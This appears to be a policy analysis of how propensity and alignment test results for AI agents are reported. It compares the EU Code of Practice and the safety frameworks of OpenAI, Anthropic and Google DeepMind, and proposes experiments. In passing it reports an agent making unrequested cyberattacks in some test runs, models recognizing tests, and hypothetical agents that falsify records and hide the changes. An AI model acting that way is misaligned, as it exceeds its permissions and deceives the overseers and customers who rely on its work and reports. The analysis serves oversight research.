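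No one appears to have published a reporting standard for propensity or alignment tests. The recent proposals are tests, not reporting standards, and their reporting is uneven. *AM-Bench* gives the number of scenarios and runs, the temperature and the name of the grading model. It also reports that the grader often mistook neutral phrases for malicious ones, which is useful to know because false alarms inflate low rates. But it used a temperature of 1.0 to get varied responses, which doesn't show that customers use that setting.

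The best arrangement is probably one standard with a required supplement for misbehavior. The nine configuration fields would stay the same. The supplement would cover the choice of scenarios and their weights, the number discarded, the severity of each case, the worst rate as well as the average, and signs that the model recognized the test. Testers already have most of this information in their files, except for the weights, because an outside tester rarely knows how customers use a product.

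### What the European Code requires

Even a report with all these fields needs a limit to compare the rate with. An obvious place to look for one is the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

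*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats propensities as a source of risk. The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Developers who sign the Code must evaluate propensities as well as capabilities, and describe both to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report before release.

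The rules on limits are weaker. For each serious risk, a developer defines levels of risk, called "systemic risk tiers", and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. They must also be "defined in terms of model capabilities", while propensities are optional. Developers can use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the Code names, which include loss of human control over a model. So even for loss of control, which the Code links to misalignment and deception, a developer must define a capability tier but doesn't have to set a limit on how often the model misbehaves.

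The Code doesn't supply numbers either. Each developer writes its own tiers and adds a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. Two companies could therefore find the same misbehavior rate and reach opposite decisions, though it would be difficult to write a number that suits every model.

The Model Report would give the AI Office much of what it needs. Samwald and colleagues ask for it to include all relevant evaluation results, the scoring and elicitation methods, and comparisons across model versions and test settings. The developer must also provide the system prompt and explain which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case for release, a requirement similar to STREAM's criterion on falsification.

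Developers must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a reader understand a test, but they are too few to check a low rate of misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, five random runs have only about a 10% chance of including a case. A 95% chance would require about 150 runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public can't. Developers publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

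Appendix 3, on model evaluations, shows the problem with applying capability rules to misbehavior. Developers must use elicitation that brings out both a model's capabilities and its propensities, and the glossary defines elicitation as work to measure "the full range" of both. For GPT-5.2 on those multiple-choice questions, the full range runs from under 1% to 99%. The appendix also includes an instruction to match the expected context of use, including the scaffold and tools, which should take priority when developers measure a misbehavior rate.

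The appendix also requires external validity, meaning that results should be a reasonable guide to behavior outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from the real world. This is close to a requirement to state what the scenarios represent, but the Code gives it only as an example and doesn't mention weights or discarded scenarios.

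### What the companies have promised

The companies' own safety frameworks are the other likely source of a limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the current versions in November 2025 were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. None of the three companies is known to have set a numerical limit for any misbehavior rate in its framework, or to have named the configurations that such a limit would cover. A limit could still exist, since the companies revise these documents often and may have unpublished internal limits.

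OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is a capability described in words. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches it if, for example, it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A model that could do this but never did so without permission would still cross the threshold. AISI's finding that Astra carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs measures behavior rather than capability, and the threshold as described includes no rate to compare it with.

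OpenAI may change this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, includes alignment tests and close monitoring of behavior in its plan for models used inside the company. For a threshold check, readers would also need to know how much misbehavior in those tests would make OpenAI stop using a model.

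Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy tied stronger safeguards mainly to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic has since replaced it, and neither version is known to set a numerical limit on misbehavior.

Google DeepMind's framework is also built around "critical capability levels". Version 3.0 extended these levels to misalignment, but they are based on a model's ability to undermine human control, not on how often it tries. Again, the framework has no known limit on the rate of misbehavior.

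A reasonable argument for this approach is that a model that can't carry out a dangerous attack is safe in that respect whatever its propensities, and that capability is easier to establish than good behavior. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behavior, and a claim that the behavior is good enough needs a number to support it.

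### Reporting a rate when nobody has set a limit

If no limit applies, testers should say so and report the counts and the upper end of the interval for each configuration, so that their results are useful if someone sets a limit later.

If the highest of these upper ends is 2.9%, the developer shouldn't then set its limit at 3% and announce that the model passes. It could instead set a limit for its next model and publish the rule before testing begins.

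Customers could also set limits. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to normal use, with stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. If an agent falsifies 2% of records, and an accountant who reviews all its work catches 80% of those, 0.4% of records remain falsified. The customer would have to measure how many the accountant catches, though, because an agent that falsifies records may also hide the changes well.

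### Settling the dispute

The simplest useful experiment would test whether the extra fields change any decisions. Researchers could take ten models and measure each one's misbehavior rate twice, once in a single harsh configuration and once over a sample of situations weighted by real use. If both methods ranked the models in the same order, and the same models passed under a limit suited to each method, one well-documented configuration would be enough and the supplement would be mostly wasted effort. The AM-Bench results make this seem unlikely, but they aren't weighted by real use.

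A better experiment would compare test reports with what agents do in customer sessions. Developers could have people check a random sample of these sessions, with suitable privacy protections, and count the misbehavior. If they found 50 cases in 10,000 independent sessions, the rate would be 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 0.7%. Before seeing these figures, two groups of forecasters would predict them from the developers' test reports. One group would get only the ordinary configuration fields, and the other would also get the supplement. If the second group's predictions were no closer, there would be little reason to make developers fill in the supplement.
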